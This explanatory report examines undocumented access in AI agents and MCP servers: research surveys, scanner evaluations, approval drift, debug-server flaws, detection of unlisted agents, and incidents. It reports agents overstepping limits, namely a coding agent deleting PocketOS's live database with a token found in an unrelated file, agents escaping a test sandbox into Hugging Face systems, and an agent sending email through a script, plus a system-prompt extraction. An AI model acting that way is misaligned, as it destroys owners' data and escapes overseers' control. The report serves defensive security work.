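Most of these researchers only read tool lists. Censys never tried to run a tool. Knostic also chose not to, because a call could change the owner's data or run up charges. Zhou and colleagues went further by testing logins, but used their own accounts and stopped before reaching real users' data. Padilla sent test inputs to tools on other people's live servers without asking the owners first.

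Padilla followed the Menlo Report, a set of ethical principles for internet research. Padilla describes testing only servers on the public internet and stopping once a test had shown that a flaw existed. Padilla kept no data from the servers and limited simultaneous connections to three per domain on the large hosting platforms. Maintainers received each report before the public did.

There is a good case for this work, because the only way to find out whether a listed tool runs is to call it. The 68 reports also gave maintainers a chance to fix flaws they may not have known about, on servers that attackers could find too. A diary published by the SANS Internet Storm Center describes a machine that ran no MCP software but received MCP opening messages from 49 addresses in two weeks. Some of those messages may have come from surveys like these.

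The safeguards still leave some risks to the owners. Corvus sends test inputs to the tools that a server lists, and a tool that sends messages or places orders might do so whatever the input. Padilla describes the inputs as "benign or controlled" but does not explain how Corvus avoids such side effects. In the document-search case, the evidence of a flaw was a reply much larger than normal, so the server had sent extra records to Padilla's computer, even though Padilla did not read or keep them.

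It is also unclear which servers Padilla considered fair to test. The paper says that testing covered only servers with "no authentication requirement". But on 21 July, 358 of the 464 confirmed servers had no tools that could be used without a credential. Even if every other server in the study was open, there were at most 282 open servers, and Corvus tested 414. The statement can be correct if it means that a server answered the opening message without a login. In that case, at least 132 of the tested servers either offered no tools or required a credential to use them.

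Consent is the harder problem. Padilla cites the lack of a login as part of the ethical basis for testing, but a login may be missing by mistake, as it was at the company with the customer database, which had not invited anyone to use its tools. CodeWall could at least point to McKinsey's policy on reporting flaws, whatever it covered, but many of the developers in Padilla's study had no such policy.

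Reading a tool list is easier to defend than calling the tools, because the server offers the list to any client that connects and the request changes nothing. The firmware researchers avoided having to justify live tests by testing devices in their own possession. Much MCP software is free to download, and the flaws that Padilla describes in detail were in the software itself, so testing a private copy would probably have revealed them. Live tests are easier to justify for questions that a copy can't answer, such as whether a particular owner has switched on a login.

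## What agent scanners check and what they miss

The internet surveys covered only what servers expose to outsiders. A company checking its own agents can also read a server's code, compare the server with an earlier version, or test the agent while it runs. Free scanners now automate parts of this work, but each method finds only some kinds of undocumented access, and many of the results are wrong.

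### The main open scanners

According to its documentation, Agent Scan (formerly mcp-scan), from the security company Snyk, searches a computer for agents' configuration files, starts the MCP servers listed in them and reads each server's tool descriptions. It runs some checks locally and sends tool names and descriptions to Snyk for other checks. Starting a local server runs its code, so by default Agent Scan asks for consent before starting each one.

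Snyk also advertised a check for changed tools in an early release. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) found that this check compared only the tools' descriptions and that version 0.4.6 removed it.

Cisco's *MCP Scanner* examines what a server declares, including its tools, prompts and instructions. It can check these using fixed text patterns, a language model, a Cisco service, or all three. Its "behavioural" mode reads the server's source code rather than observing the server as it runs. Cisco recommends this mode when the source is available and the other methods when it isn't.

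AI-Infra-Guard scans the widest range of targets. Its developer, Tencent Zhuque Lab, lists separate modules for MCP servers, live agents and skills (packages of instructions and code that extend an agent).

| Scanner | Reads the tool list | Reads MCP server code | Calls tools or talks to the agent | Compares versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Scan | Yes | No | No | Not since version 0.4.6 |
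| MCP Scanner | Yes | Optional | Not documented | Not documented |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not documented |

None of the three scanners advertises a feature that compares an agent's tools with the manual that users receive. Someone has to make that comparison by hand, though the scanners can supply the list of tools. Agent Scan, for example, has a command that prints the tool descriptions without analysing them.

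### What the tool list leaves out

Reading the tool list can show where declared access differs from documented access, but it can't reveal tools that a server runs without listing, as the Kubernetes server did.

Scanners that read tool lists have also done badly at detecting malicious servers. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) tested Cisco's scanner on the tool lists from 1,907 agent sessions. The scanner flagged 15.9% of the sessions with tampered servers and 16.3% of the others, so an alert gave almost no information about which sessions the study counted as attacks. It missed reworded malicious instructions and changes made only in the code.

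This test was hard for the scanner because the researchers used only its offline text patterns, without the language model or Cisco's service. They also counted as negatives some sessions they call "dormant" or "latent". If servers in those sessions had been tampered with but their attacks never ran, some of the false alarms may have been reasonable warnings.

An older test gave a similar result. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) describes 120 purpose-built malicious servers, of which mcp-scan detected 4, all with poisoned tool descriptions. Snyk has since changed mcp-scan, so the figure shows the limits of one early version.

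### Searching code for powerful functions

A scanner that reads the code can find functions that the tool list doesn't mention. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) describes a prototype, mcp-sec-audit, that searches Python code and tool descriptions for words and patterns associated with risky capabilities.

Six of its categories cover what a server can do: read files, write files, run commands, make outgoing network connections, accept incoming ones, and read the environment settings where local servers often keep credentials. Three more cover descriptions written to manipulate the model through hidden instructions, altered inputs or a changed order of tool use. The program weights its findings and combines them into a risk score from low to critical. It can also run a server in a sandbox, send it test inputs and record what the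 server does.

| Test set | Mode | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 purpose-built malicious tool | Code and descriptions | Found all 3 of its capabilities |
| 491 samples of poisoned tools, based on 45 real servers | Descriptions | Detected 367 (74.7%) |
| 9 deliberately vulnerable servers | Code and descriptions | Detected 2 of 2 in Python, 0 of 7 in JavaScript |
| The same 9 servers | Running in a sandbox | Detected all 9 |

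Huang and colleagues also report a 100% detection rate for the poisoned samples that contained an indicator of a capability. The other 124 samples had none, so this figure means only that the program found its patterns wherever they occurred. The 74.7% rate is more useful to someone who doesn't know in advance which samples have indicators.

The risk scores are a bigger problem. All 491 samples came from a benchmark of attacks, yet the program rated 92.3% of them low risk and the rest medium. The researchers suggest that a company could automatically block new code rated critical. No reported result, including those for the vulnerable servers, was rated critical, so this rule would have blocked nothing in the tests.

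The sandbox results look stronger, but five of the seven JavaScript servers received the same score, 60.7, even though their flaws ranged from outdated software packages to hidden instructions. The score may reflect something the servers have in common, such as ordinary start-up activity, more than their individual flaws. A false-alarm rate would settle the question, but Huang and colleagues did not test any harmless servers. They acknowledge that harmless code can match the patterns. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) reports this kind of error in another scanner, which often treated ordinary file access as evidence of an attack.

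This approach can reveal part of the gap between declared and reachable access. If a tool's description mentions only searching but its code also writes files, a reviewer can see the difference. But the program only lists capabilities, so a person has to decide which ones the server doesn't need. It also can't determine the scope of a credential. For the help-desk agent, it would report that the server makes network connections but provide no information about the 30 operations that the ticketing system permits.

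### When the description and the code disagree

A scanner can also check whether each tool's code does what its description promises. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents DCIChecker, which does this. For each tool, it collects the main function and the functions it calls, up to three levels deep. It then asks a language model whether the description and the code agree, and also whether they conflict. If the answers contradict each other, DCIChecker uses a further query to review the reasons for each and decide between them.

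Shi and colleagues ran DCIChecker on 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers. It found 1,907 tools (9.93%) whose descriptions didn't match their code, and 35% of the servers had at least one. Another 2,170 tools had no description, possibly because some developers don't realise that a common MCP library takes the description from a comment in the code.

The most common of these inconsistencies, at 35.4%, was the reverse of undocumented access: a description that promised more than the code could do. Undeclared side effects, such as changing stored data or sending information elsewhere, made up 24.8%, or about 470 tools. Other tools had whole functions that their descriptions left out. The researchers give the example of a weather tool that also saves the user's search history and reports each search to an analytics service. The developer may mean no harm, but the user and the model would have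 no information about either behavior.

Two reviewers checked 400 results by hand, half for tools that DCIChecker had labeled consistent and half for tools it had labeled inconsistent. A third researcher settled disagreements. They found 8 false alarms and 5 missed cases, so DCIChecker had detected 192 of the 197 real inconsistencies in the sample, or 97%.

That percentage overstates the detection rate in ordinary use, because inconsistent tools made up half of the sample but only about a tenth of the full set. DCIChecker labeled 15,123 tools consistent. If it was wrong about 5 in every 200, it missed around 380 inconsistent tools, and its detection rate was closer to 83%. This estimate is rough because it depends on only five cases.

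Agent Scan flagged 50 of the same 197 inconsistencies, and another scanner, MCP-Shield, flagged 21. A clean report from either is therefore weak evidence that a server's descriptions are complete. Neither scanner was designed to find such inconsistencies, so the figures don't measure how well they perform at their intended purpose.

Cisco's source-code mode is closer in purpose, but it also did poorly in a separate comparison. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) reports that the mode raised two alerts across 100 servers, both false. One flagged the ordinary use of an access key, and the other linked code to a tool that the server didn't offer. The paper's own scanner raised 150 alerts on the same servers, of which the researchers confirmed 124.

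### How many findings survive a hand check

Anyone can publish an MCP server in the public MCP registry, a directory that clients use to find and install servers. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) collected all 21,643 servers listed there in August 2026 and scanned the source code of 14,353 for eight kinds of problem, using 31 text patterns. The scan found at least one problem in 15.2% of the scanned servers and a high-severity one in 11.1%.

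Kraishan then checked 294 of the findings by hand, 42 from each of the seven kinds the scanner had found. Only 165 (56%) were real. Accuracy ranged from 93% for software dependencies without a fixed version to 17% for flaws that let outsiders run commands.

Kraishan corrected each rate by multiplying it by the share of sampled findings that were real. For example, the scanner reported that 9.57% of servers were open to the network without authentication. Of the 42 such findings in the sample, 30 were real, so the corrected rate is 9.57% × 30/42, or 6.8%. The corrected rates for all three high-severity kinds add up to about 7.6%, compared with the uncorrected 11.1%. Kraishan doesn't correct the 15.2%, but the corrected rates for all seven kinds add up to 11.7%, so the true share of servers with any of these findings is probably no higher than that.

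The hand check affects the results on permissions most. "Ambient authority" findings cover servers that grant themselves overly broad access, a problem similar to a credential that permits too much. The scanner reported such findings in 127 servers, but only 10 of the 42 in the sample were real. The census is therefore very weak evidence of how common excessive permissions are.

The scanner may also have missed many problems. Kraishan checked 120 files in which it had found nothing, and 2 had a real flaw. Kraishan calls this miss rate small, but the scanner checked almost 249,000 files. If the 120 were typical, about 4,000 files would have undetected flaws, compared with 4,719 findings in total, many of them false, but two cases are too few for a reliable estimate. One person did all the labelling, though Kraishan counted undecidable findings as false to avoid exaggerating the scanner's accuracy.

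Using several scanners doesn't remove the need for hand checks, because they often flag different skills. *After the Party* (2026) compares three scanners on 61,990 skills for the agent OpenClaw. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 of the skills, but only 446 were flagged by all three. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) found that VirusTotal flagged 73% of the skills the marketplace had judged malicious, while SkillSpector flagged 7%. For the skills judged suspicious rather than malicious, SkillSpector raised most of the warnings. The scanners partly check for different things, so a skill that only one flags may still be a problem.

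### Servers that change under the same name

Even an accurate review describes only one version of a server. Kraishan compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers that had published more than one, and found that 4,547 (51.1%) had changed their description, software packages or network address. Of these, 370 had moved an address to a different host while keeping the same registry name. According to Kraishan, MCP has no way to notify clients that have already installed a server about such changes.

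A change of host could mean that an attacker has taken over a server, but companies also change hosting providers. Kraishan says that most of the 370 moves were surely routine, though the census did not investigate them individually. The registry data looks the same in either case, so a change of host is a good reason to ask users for approval again, but not to accuse the developer.

Kraishan also reports "silent" changes in 40.6% of these servers, meaning that the server's description or destination changed while its identifiers stayed the same. In most cases, only the description changed. Any edit to the description counts, whether it corrects a spelling mistake or states a new purpose.

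Servers with silent changes had almost three times the odds of a high-severity finding. Kraishan suggests that both may come from careless development, and that frequent changes could be an easily checked warning sign. But larger programs were also more likely to have findings, and the odds are not adjusted for size. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026), an 89-day study of a registry, also warns that reviewers who prioritise servers with a history of changes will miss some outdated descriptions.

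The census can't show how often tools change, because the registry doesn't store tool definitions. If a developer added a tool that deletes files to a server, the server's registry entry would change only if the developer also edited one of the recorded fields.

### Why an approval can lapse

Ameur and colleagues studied changes to the tools themselves. In one version of Desktop Commander, a server that lets agents run commands, the command tool accepted only a command and a time limit. The next version also accepted a choice of shell, the program that interprets the command. A user might have approved the earlier version assuming that commands would run in one particular shell, with rules written for it, but after the update the agent could choose another.

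The old approval remained in force because hosts such as VS Code save approvals under an identifier based on the tool's name. A user approves a tool after seeing its name, description and perhaps its inputs. When the server later sends a new definition with the same name, the host finds the saved approval and doesn't ask again, even though the user never saw the new definition.

To find out how often this could matter, Ameur and colleagues compared 604 releases of 39 MCP server packages. They found 580 changes to a tool's inputs that left all old requests valid, so nothing would have broken and drawn attention to them. At least 76 of these changes added or widened an input with real authority, such as one that sets where data goes or which project the tool acts on. An automated labeller had first flagged 84 changes, all in six servers, with 62 of them in two packages. The problem is therefore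 real, but these figures don't measure how common it is across MCP servers.

The researchers also checked whether eight MCP products would ask for approval again after such a change. They could determine the behaviour of six, and none of those asked again. Three of the six are libraries for developers, one is mcp-scan, and only two, VS Code and Claude Code, are applications in which users approve tools. The researchers read VS Code's source and Claude Code's documentation but did not run either, so the evidence is strongest for the libraries. A company that builds an agent with one of those libraries can add its own check.

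Asking users for approval again after every change would be safe but tiresome. For existing tools, it would have produced 2,004 new requests across the 39 packages in 21 months, including 807 for changes to only a description or title. Ameur and colleagues propose asking only when the new definition may allow something the old one did not. This would have reduced the total to 645, which they acknowledge could still lead users to approve requests without reading them.

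Comparing definitions can't detect a change in the code behind an unchanged definition. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) gives an example from DBHub, a database server. In read-only mode, version 0.22.2 carried out a request that changed data, while version 0.22.6 rejected the same request. The later version was safer here, which is another reason not to treat every change as an attack.

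Version numbers don't reliably show whether a tool's responses have changed, either. *ProbeID* (2026) describes a test that repeated the same requests to 16 servers over about eleven weeks. Seven tools began to give different responses, although every server's reported version stayed the same. New data can also change a tool's responses, so this doesn't prove that anyone had altered the code.

Comparing versions shows when an earlier review is out of date. If a server adds a tool after the manual was written, the comparison shows that the server now declares a tool the manual doesn't cover. It misses access that was undocumented from the start, such as a debug function present in every version, because that access never appears as a change.

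### Testing an agent while it runs

AI-Infra-Guard can test running systems as well as read their code. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng et al., 2026) explains that the two methods need different evidence. A scanner connected to a live MCP server can't see the source code, so it reads the tool list, calls tools that look risky and examines the responses. Because the scanner writes the test inputs itself, it must base its findings on the responses, not on suspicious requests.

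When testing a complete agent, the scanner may have no access to the tool list and can only converse with the agent. It first profiles the agent's abilities. Four separate testers then look for leaked data, misuse of tools, compliance with instructions hidden in documents, and access to other users' information.

Some of the resulting evidence is strong. If a tester plants a unique marker that only a working tool could retrieve, and the marker appears in the agent's reply, the agent must have used the tool. Evidence about other users' data is weaker. Yang and colleagues call it subjective because the tester needs to know which data each user is allowed to see. A language model can also invent a convincing customer record.

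Only this approach tests the agent with its real credentials, so it can reveal some differences between declared and reachable access that aren't visible in the code alone. If the help-desk agent deletes a test account, the tester knows that the credential permits deletion and that the agent has a way to do it. A failed attempt proves less, because the agent may have refused or misunderstood the request. Calling a live tool can have side effects, as with the internet-wide tests.

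AI-Infra-Guard isn't designed to produce a complete inventory, because every message to a commercial agent costs money. The scanner stops looking for a type of problem once it has confirmed one example. If the agent seems to lack an ability, based on its profile, the scanner sends at most one light test for it. The scanner may therefore barely test a tool that the profile wrongly omits.

Yang and colleagues report that the main weakness of language models as auditors is finding too many problems, so they devote considerable space in their instructions for auditing MCP servers to what not to report. They give no detection or false-alarm rate in their section on testing agents, but they do publish results for the module that scans skills, which they tested by giving nine models the same instructions. The false-alarm rate ranged from 1.2% with Gemini 3.5 Flash to 18.7% with GPT 5.5. Two companies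 could therefore get different answers from the same scanner on the same skill if they chose different models.

### Asking an agent what it can do

The easiest way to get a list of an agent's tools is to ask the agent. No one seems to have published measurements of how often agents omit tools or list ones they don't have, so the reliability of these lists in practice is unknown.

At best, a model asked to list its tools can accurately repeat the descriptions it got from the host. That would reveal declared tools that the manual omits, but not unlisted tools or, usually, the scope of a credential. The answer may also omit tools that the developer told the model to keep confidential, or include a tool that similar agents commonly have but this one lacks.

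*Exposed AI Agents in the Wild* (Paz Slavin and Zamir, 2025) describes an agent that gave an incomplete account of its abilities. The two researchers work for Ionix, which sells software for finding exposed systems. They found a public MCP server that required no login and had a tool for giving tasks to an agent with a web browser. They got the agent to reveal its instructions and a list of its abilities, such as visiting pages, clicking, extracting text and writing scripts. The list didn't include the agent's ability to read files and list folder contents on the computer where it ran, which the researchers confirmed using non-sensitive system files.

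The agent's list may have been accurate. A browser can open local files unless someone prevents it, as Perplexity did in Comet, so "visiting pages" may have included opening local files. Paz Slavin and Zamir don't report comparing the list with the agent's configuration, so we can't tell from this case whether the agent omitted or invented any tools. They also don't name the operator or say how it responded.

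An agent's answer can still be a useful lead. If it mentions a tool that isn't in the manual, a tester can try the tool and look for a result that the model couldn't have made up. An operator can check the host's configuration and the server's tool list, which are better sources because they don't depend on what the model remembers or whether it answers.

Even an honest and complete list of an agent's tools may not show the operator every action the agent can take. In *Your Agent Has a Side Door*, Ben Greenberg recounts a story that Michael Forrester of Accenture told at a conference. An employee wanted an agent to send an email, but the company had not given it an email tool, and the agent would have been correct to say so if asked. It wrote a script that sent the message through Outlook, using the employee's own access.

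## Debug servers and unlisted agents on developers' machines

A company can scan only the agents it knows about, but developers often run agent software that their employer has never listed. Some of this software starts small servers in the background. MCP Inspector, a debugging tool, and OpenCode, a coding agent, each started a server that ran commands without checking who had sent them. Both projects have since fixed the flaw, but a company can update only the copies it can find. Canale and Soulis built a program that searches employees' computers for unapproved agents, and tested what it misses.

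### A debugging tool that ran commands for anyone

MCP Inspector is a free tool from Anthropic for testing MCP servers. It is a debug channel, an interface through which developers inspect or steer a program. The developer works on a web page that sends requests to a proxy, which passes them to the MCP server. Like Comet's interface, the proxy also has to start local servers, so it accepts a command from the page and runs it.

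GitLab's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025) reports that the proxy did not authenticate these requests in any version before 0.14.1. Anyone who could reach the proxy could run programs on the developer's computer. GitLab rates the flaw 9.6 out of 10 and credits Rémy Marot of the security company Tenable with finding it.

Tenable's researchers found the flaw through little more than ordinary use of the tool. They describe opening the web page, trying to connect to a dummy server and watching the traffic. The request to the proxy contained a command but no password or token. The researchers then sent a command that only paused for ten seconds, and the proxy ran it. Anthropic received the first report on 26 March 2025 and an independent one from Oligo Security 23 days later, according to Wiz's *CVE-2025-49596*. The public advisory followed on 13 June.

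*Merge commit from fork*, the update that fixed the flaw in MCP Inspector, shows that the tool's instructions already warned developers not to expose the proxy to untrusted networks, because it can start programs. But Tenable found that by default the proxy accepted connections from every network the computer was on, so developers who read the warning were still exposed unless they changed the settings.

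Some developers may not have known they were running the proxy. Oligo Security's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector* notes that Anthropic's beginner instructions for building MCP servers in Python recommended a command that started Inspector by default.

### Why a local address gave too little protection

Developers often treat a service as private and leave out the login if it accepts connections only at a local address, which other computers cannot reach. Anyone on the same office network could have reached Inspector's proxy, but the start-up message could easily have given the impression that the proxy was private, because it displayed a local address for the web page and only a port number for the proxy.

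Restricting the proxy to the local address would have blocked other computers but not websites, because code in a web page can make the developer's own browser send requests to local addresses. Browsers normally limit what one site's code can do at another address, but a server can lift these limits, and Inspector's proxy lifted them for every website. According to Tenable, a developer running Inspector could lose control of the computer just by visiting a malicious page.

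NVD's *CVE-2026-22812 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, describes the same problem in OpenCode. Before version 1.0.216, OpenCode automatically started a web server that required no authentication. Any program on the computer, or any website the user visited, could use it to run commands with the user's privileges.

Access by websites is more alarming than access by local programs. A malicious program already running under the user's account can usually run commands without OpenCode. The server also let websites run commands, which browsers are designed to prevent.

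### A server that OpenCode needs

OpenCode's server is essential to the program, unlike the leftover debugging code in some routers. OpenCode's *Server* explains that the text window where the user types is a client that sends work to the server. Code editors and other programs can connect too. The server's documented functions include running commands and answering the agent's permission requests, so a connected program can approve an action in the user's place.

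The NVD entry does not explain how the finder noticed the flaw. An OpenCode developer posting as thdxr on the forum Hacker News wrote that the finder had emailed an unmonitored address from a different project. The developer took the blame because OpenCode's main project had no proper page on reporting security flaws, and said that the team fixed the problem as soon as it heard. Padilla had the same problem with many MCP developers, who had no security contact.

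GitLab's *CVE-2026-22813* (2026) describes a related flaw in OpenCode's browser interface. A malicious website could run its own code inside that interface and use it to run commands on the user's computer. Blocking requests from other websites would not stop this, because the requests would come from OpenCode's own page.

### What the fixes changed

From version 0.14.1, Inspector generates a random token each time it starts, and the proxy refuses requests without it. The proxy also listens only on the local address by default and checks which web page a request came from. Tenable notes that other open-source projects include Inspector, so their developers had to update their copies too.

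Developers can still turn the token off with a setting whose name begins with "DANGEROUSLY". A later copy of the instructions, *MCP Inspector*, warns that doing so exposes the computer to attacks through the browser, and that even a malicious advertisement could carry one out. According to Model Context Protocol's *Connecting stdio vs. HTTP servers*, nobody can turn off the current version's check on where requests come from, and Inspector now refuses to listen on all networks unless the developer explicitly allows it. The version packaged for Docker, a system that runs programs in isolated containers, is an exception because it has to listen on all of the container's networks. The documentation warns that a common shorthand for opening the container's port would put Inspector on the local network, including the page that reveals its token.

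OpenCode's fix was more controversial. One reader complained to thdxr that the team had only turned the server off by default, without warning people who turn it on. According to OpenCode's undated server page, though, a server starts whenever the program does, so it's unclear exactly what the update turned off. Another reader called the new limits on websites a huge improvement but wanted protection from malicious programs on the computer or network, and later noted that OpenCode had added a password.

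The server page describes that password as optional. In OpenCode 2, a server started by hand generates a password if the user hasn't set one, according to *OpenCode Server*, documentation for OpenChamber, a separate app that works with OpenCode. OpenChamber can also read the password of OpenCode's background server from a file, and other programs under the same account presumably can too. The password therefore protects mainly against websites and other computers.

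The server is also harder to notice in OpenCode 2. OpenCode's *Troubleshooting* describes a shared background server that manages sessions, plugins and permissions, and according to OpenChamber's documentation, this server keeps running after the user closes the window. A developer who thinks the agent is off may still have a server running that can execute commands.

### Why companies search for unlisted agents

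An employer that asks staff which agents they use will probably get incomplete answers. Canale and Soulis cite a 2025 survey in which 61% of employees said they had avoided revealing their use of AI. They also cite a Snyk study of nearly 10,000 developer environments, in which 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server installed.

They argue that agents could make the number of unapproved tools grow faster, because agents create scripts, automations and MCP servers, and some of these act as agents themselves. Suppose a company has X unapproved items this month. It retires a share δ of them each month. A share φ of the items are themselves agents, and each of these creates σ new items a month. A employees use unapproved agents, and each of them adds ρ items. The total next month is

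(1 − δ + σφ)X + ρA

If σφ is larger than δ, the total grows exponentially. In Canale and Soulis's illustration, σφ is 0.10 and ρ is 0.5. If a company retires 5% of the items each month (δ = 0.05), the total keeps growing. If it retires 15%, and every employee eventually uses an unapproved agent, the total levels off at 0.5 / (0.15 − 0.10), or 10 items per employee.

Canale and Soulis chose these values to show how the model behaves, and they know of no measurement of σ. The model is therefore not evidence that any real company faces runaway growth. Its more modest practical point is that a company can't deliberately retire a tool it hasn't found.

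### The traces an agent leaves

Canale and Soulis sort agents and related software into nine classes. Five consist mostly of finished products: command-line coding agents, desktop agents, code editors built around AI, AI extensions for ordinary editors, and browsers with agents. The other four are programs that run models locally, software kits for building agents, home-made agents, and supporting software such as MCP servers. The classes overlap. For example, Claude Code can run inside an editor and start its own MCP servers.

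The researchers' program, Agent Detector, looks for six kinds of trace on Windows computers. Finished products leave many more of these traces than home-made agents do, as two examples from their test computer show.

| Kind of trace | Claude Code | Home-made Python agent |
|---|---|---|
| Program identity | Recognisable from its install location | Only Python's own name |
| Running processes | Had started command shells | Had started a command shell |
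| Network | Connected to Anthropic's servers | Connected to Anthropic's servers |
| Installation | Editor extension, software package and launcher | None |
| Configuration | Settings and data folders | None |
| History | Recent activity in its history folder | None |

Agent Detector uses a catalog of 39 tools to recognise finished products. The catalog includes OpenCode but not MCP Inspector, though a general rule for recognising MCP servers might catch MCP Inspector. The catalog also has 184 entries for the network addresses of AI services. If an unfamiliar program is connected to one of these services and has started a command shell, Agent Detector reports a probable agent.

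The connection matters because an agent's behaviour alone looks ordinary. A program that downloads software packages also talks to a remote server and runs commands. Canale and Soulis call two programs "behavioural twins" if they behave identically and differ only in their names or the services they contact. A detector that ignores names and services must classify both twins the same way, so if one is an agent and the other isn't, it either misses the agent or raises a false alarm about the other program.

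### Twelve test agents on one laptop

To test this, Canale and Soulis wrote 12 simple agents that contacted either real AI services, using invalid keys, or a local imitation of one, and in most cases ran harmless commands. They also ran nine harmless programs, three of which closely mimicked the agents' behaviour. They repeated everything five times on one laptop and counted an agent as detected if the detector caught it in most runs.

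| Detector | Agents detected, of 12 | Harmless programs flagged, of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Known program names only | 0 | 0 |
| Behaviour of script-running programs such as Python | 9 | 4 |
| Behaviour of any program | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

Both behavioural detectors flagged all three twins and an ordinary package installation. This supports the argument about twins, at least for detectors that use simple rules. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that a detector using finer details, such as message timing, might do better.

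Agent Detector's perfect score is much weaker evidence. An earlier version flagged one of the harmless programs, and the next version missed four agents. The researchers corrected both errors and then reused the same cases in the final test, so those five cases show only that the corrections worked. Agent Detector also caught two of the agents in only three of the five runs, and in a repeat of the test with administrator rights, it missed one of those two every time.

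The score also depends on what counts as detection. For two of the 12 agents, Agent Detector reported only that a program was communicating with an AI service, not that it was acting on the computer. A stricter count would exclude those two, leaving the 10 it recognised as probable agents.

The absence of false alarms is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how often they would occur across a whole company. The nine harmless programs were not a random sample of developers' work, and three of them were deliberately difficult. Even with a random sample, zero false alarms in nine programs would be consistent with a true rate of up to about a third.

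Canale and Soulis also compared Agent Detector's findings on the laptop with those of a separate inventory script. The results matched for all nine entries. Five were installed tools, including OpenCode, three were leftovers of uninstalled tools, and one was a tool that both correctly reported as absent. The script reads the same kinds of files as Agent Detector, so both would have missed a tool that leaves no trace in them.

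### What an hourly scan misses

In the main test, Agent Detector scanned the laptop within seconds of each agent starting. In normal use, it scans once an hour, so it can easily miss an agent that has no installed files. It missed one that ran for five seconds and stopped before the scan. It detected another agent, which connected only now and then, in 15 of 40 scans.

Agent Detector can also miss long-running agents. Some AI providers share network addresses with unrelated websites, so an address alone doesn't identify the service. For these providers, Agent Detector relies on Windows' temporary record of the website names the computer has looked up. In tests with four such providers, it could no longer identify any connection after five minutes, although every agent was still connected. If an agent keeps one connection open for an hour, a scan at a random moment has at most about a one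 in twelve chance of identifying it. Agents that reconnect often are easier to find because each new connection can renew the record.

Agent Detector also missed an agent that reached its model through an unlisted intermediary, and another inside a Linux system running on the same laptop. Most of these limits affect home-made agents more than finished products, because finished products leave files behind even when they aren't running. An hourly scan is therefore reasonable for finding out who has installed OpenCode, but poor for ruling out home-made agents.

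### Servers declared inside projects

Agent Detector also misses some of the local MCP servers that well-known agents use. It reads the configuration files in a user's own folder, where users normally list an agent's local MCP servers. But many agents also read configuration files inside individual projects, and the version that Canale and Soulis tested does not read those.

Suppose a developer's personal configuration file lists a document search server, while a project folder declares another server that can change a database. Agent Detector would report the developer's agent and the search server but not the database server, and the company might wrongly conclude that its record was complete. The project's configuration file may also be on several developers' machines, because copying a shared project usually copies its configuration files too.

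Agent Detector might still notice the database server while it is running, since in the tests it recognised a running MCP server from the command that had started it. Reading configuration files is meant to find servers that aren't running during the scan, but this doesn't work for servers listed only in project files.

Agent Detector also doesn't read servers' tool lists or determine the scope of their credentials. A company can use its findings to choose which computers to examine, then use scanners that read tool lists and code to get some of the missing information.

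### What the search reveals about employees

Agent Detector runs with full system privileges on employees' computers, so Canale and Soulis treat it as a monitoring device. It doesn't read prompts, conversations or document contents. It records that a secret key is present but not the key itself, although it briefly reads the memory where running programs keep such keys. The researchers acknowledge that hourly findings still add up to a timeline of when each person works with an agent. They say any company using the program has to decide how long to keep the records and who may search them.

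An optional company-wide report lists tools by computer instead of by user, but each laptop usually belongs to one person, so the report can still identify people. Canale and Soulis therefore advise companies to treat it as personal data. In its documentation for Intune, the management system that produces the report, Microsoft asks administrators not to collect personal data with this kind of script.

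European law allows such monitoring only under certain conditions. Canale and Soulis expect employers to rely on their legitimate interest in security rather than on consent, because employees are rarely free to refuse. They advise companies to assume they need a formal assessment of the effects on employees' privacy. In France, an employer must tell staff about a monitoring system before using it to collect information, and a company with at least 50 employees must also consult its works council. The French data protection authority generally considers permanent surveillance excessive and expects employers to check for a less intrusive alternative.

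Canale and Soulis address the privacy problem mainly by telling the user. When Agent Detector finds an unapproved agent, it displays a notice that lists the tools, links to the company's policy and explains that the security team logs the detection. The user has to tick a box to close the notice, which returns after every scan that finds the agent. The program never blocks anything, because they expect blocking to push people towards personal devices that the company can't see. The log of acceptances doesn't prove that anyone read the notice, since any program running under the user's account, including the agent, can create an entry.

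Microsoft chose a different approach for its search tool, which finds local agents from a list of named products. Microsoft says in its guidance that "end users are not notified or affected". Canale and Soulis object that silent searches give the company a list but leave employees without the information they need to follow the policy. Yet they recommend starting Agent Detector in a silent mode, to measure false alarms before anyone sees a notice. For their planned study in a real company, they would inform and consult staff first, so "silent" would mean only that no notice appears on screen.

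Better coverage would make the privacy problem worse. Reading the configuration files inside projects would reveal MCP servers that Agent Detector now misses, but it could also show which projects each employee has on their computer. Continuous monitoring would catch agents that run for only a few seconds, but would record far more of what everyone does, including people who have never used an agent.

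## Access noticed only after an agent used it: PocketOS and laboratory tests

A company can find every agent on its computers and still not know what each one can reach. In 2026 several organisations discovered an agent's access only after the agent had used it. PocketOS, a small software company, learned that one of its credentials could delete its main database when a coding agent used that credential to delete it. Anthropic found from old records that some of its tests had run with an internet connection they were not supposed to have. At OpenAI, agents escaped a restricted test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

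### A deletion that took nine seconds

PocketOS makes software that rental businesses, mostly car rental companies, use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that some customers "literally cannot operate" without the software. The company kept its data with the cloud provider Railway and used the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

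According to a news report collected by the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, the agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment (a copy of the system for trying out changes) when a credential didn't match. Without stopping to ask for help, it set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a block of storage on Railway. It searched the company's code for a way to do this and found a token in a file unrelated to the task. It then used that token to send Railway a single request.

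The volume held the live database and its recent backups, so the one request removed both.

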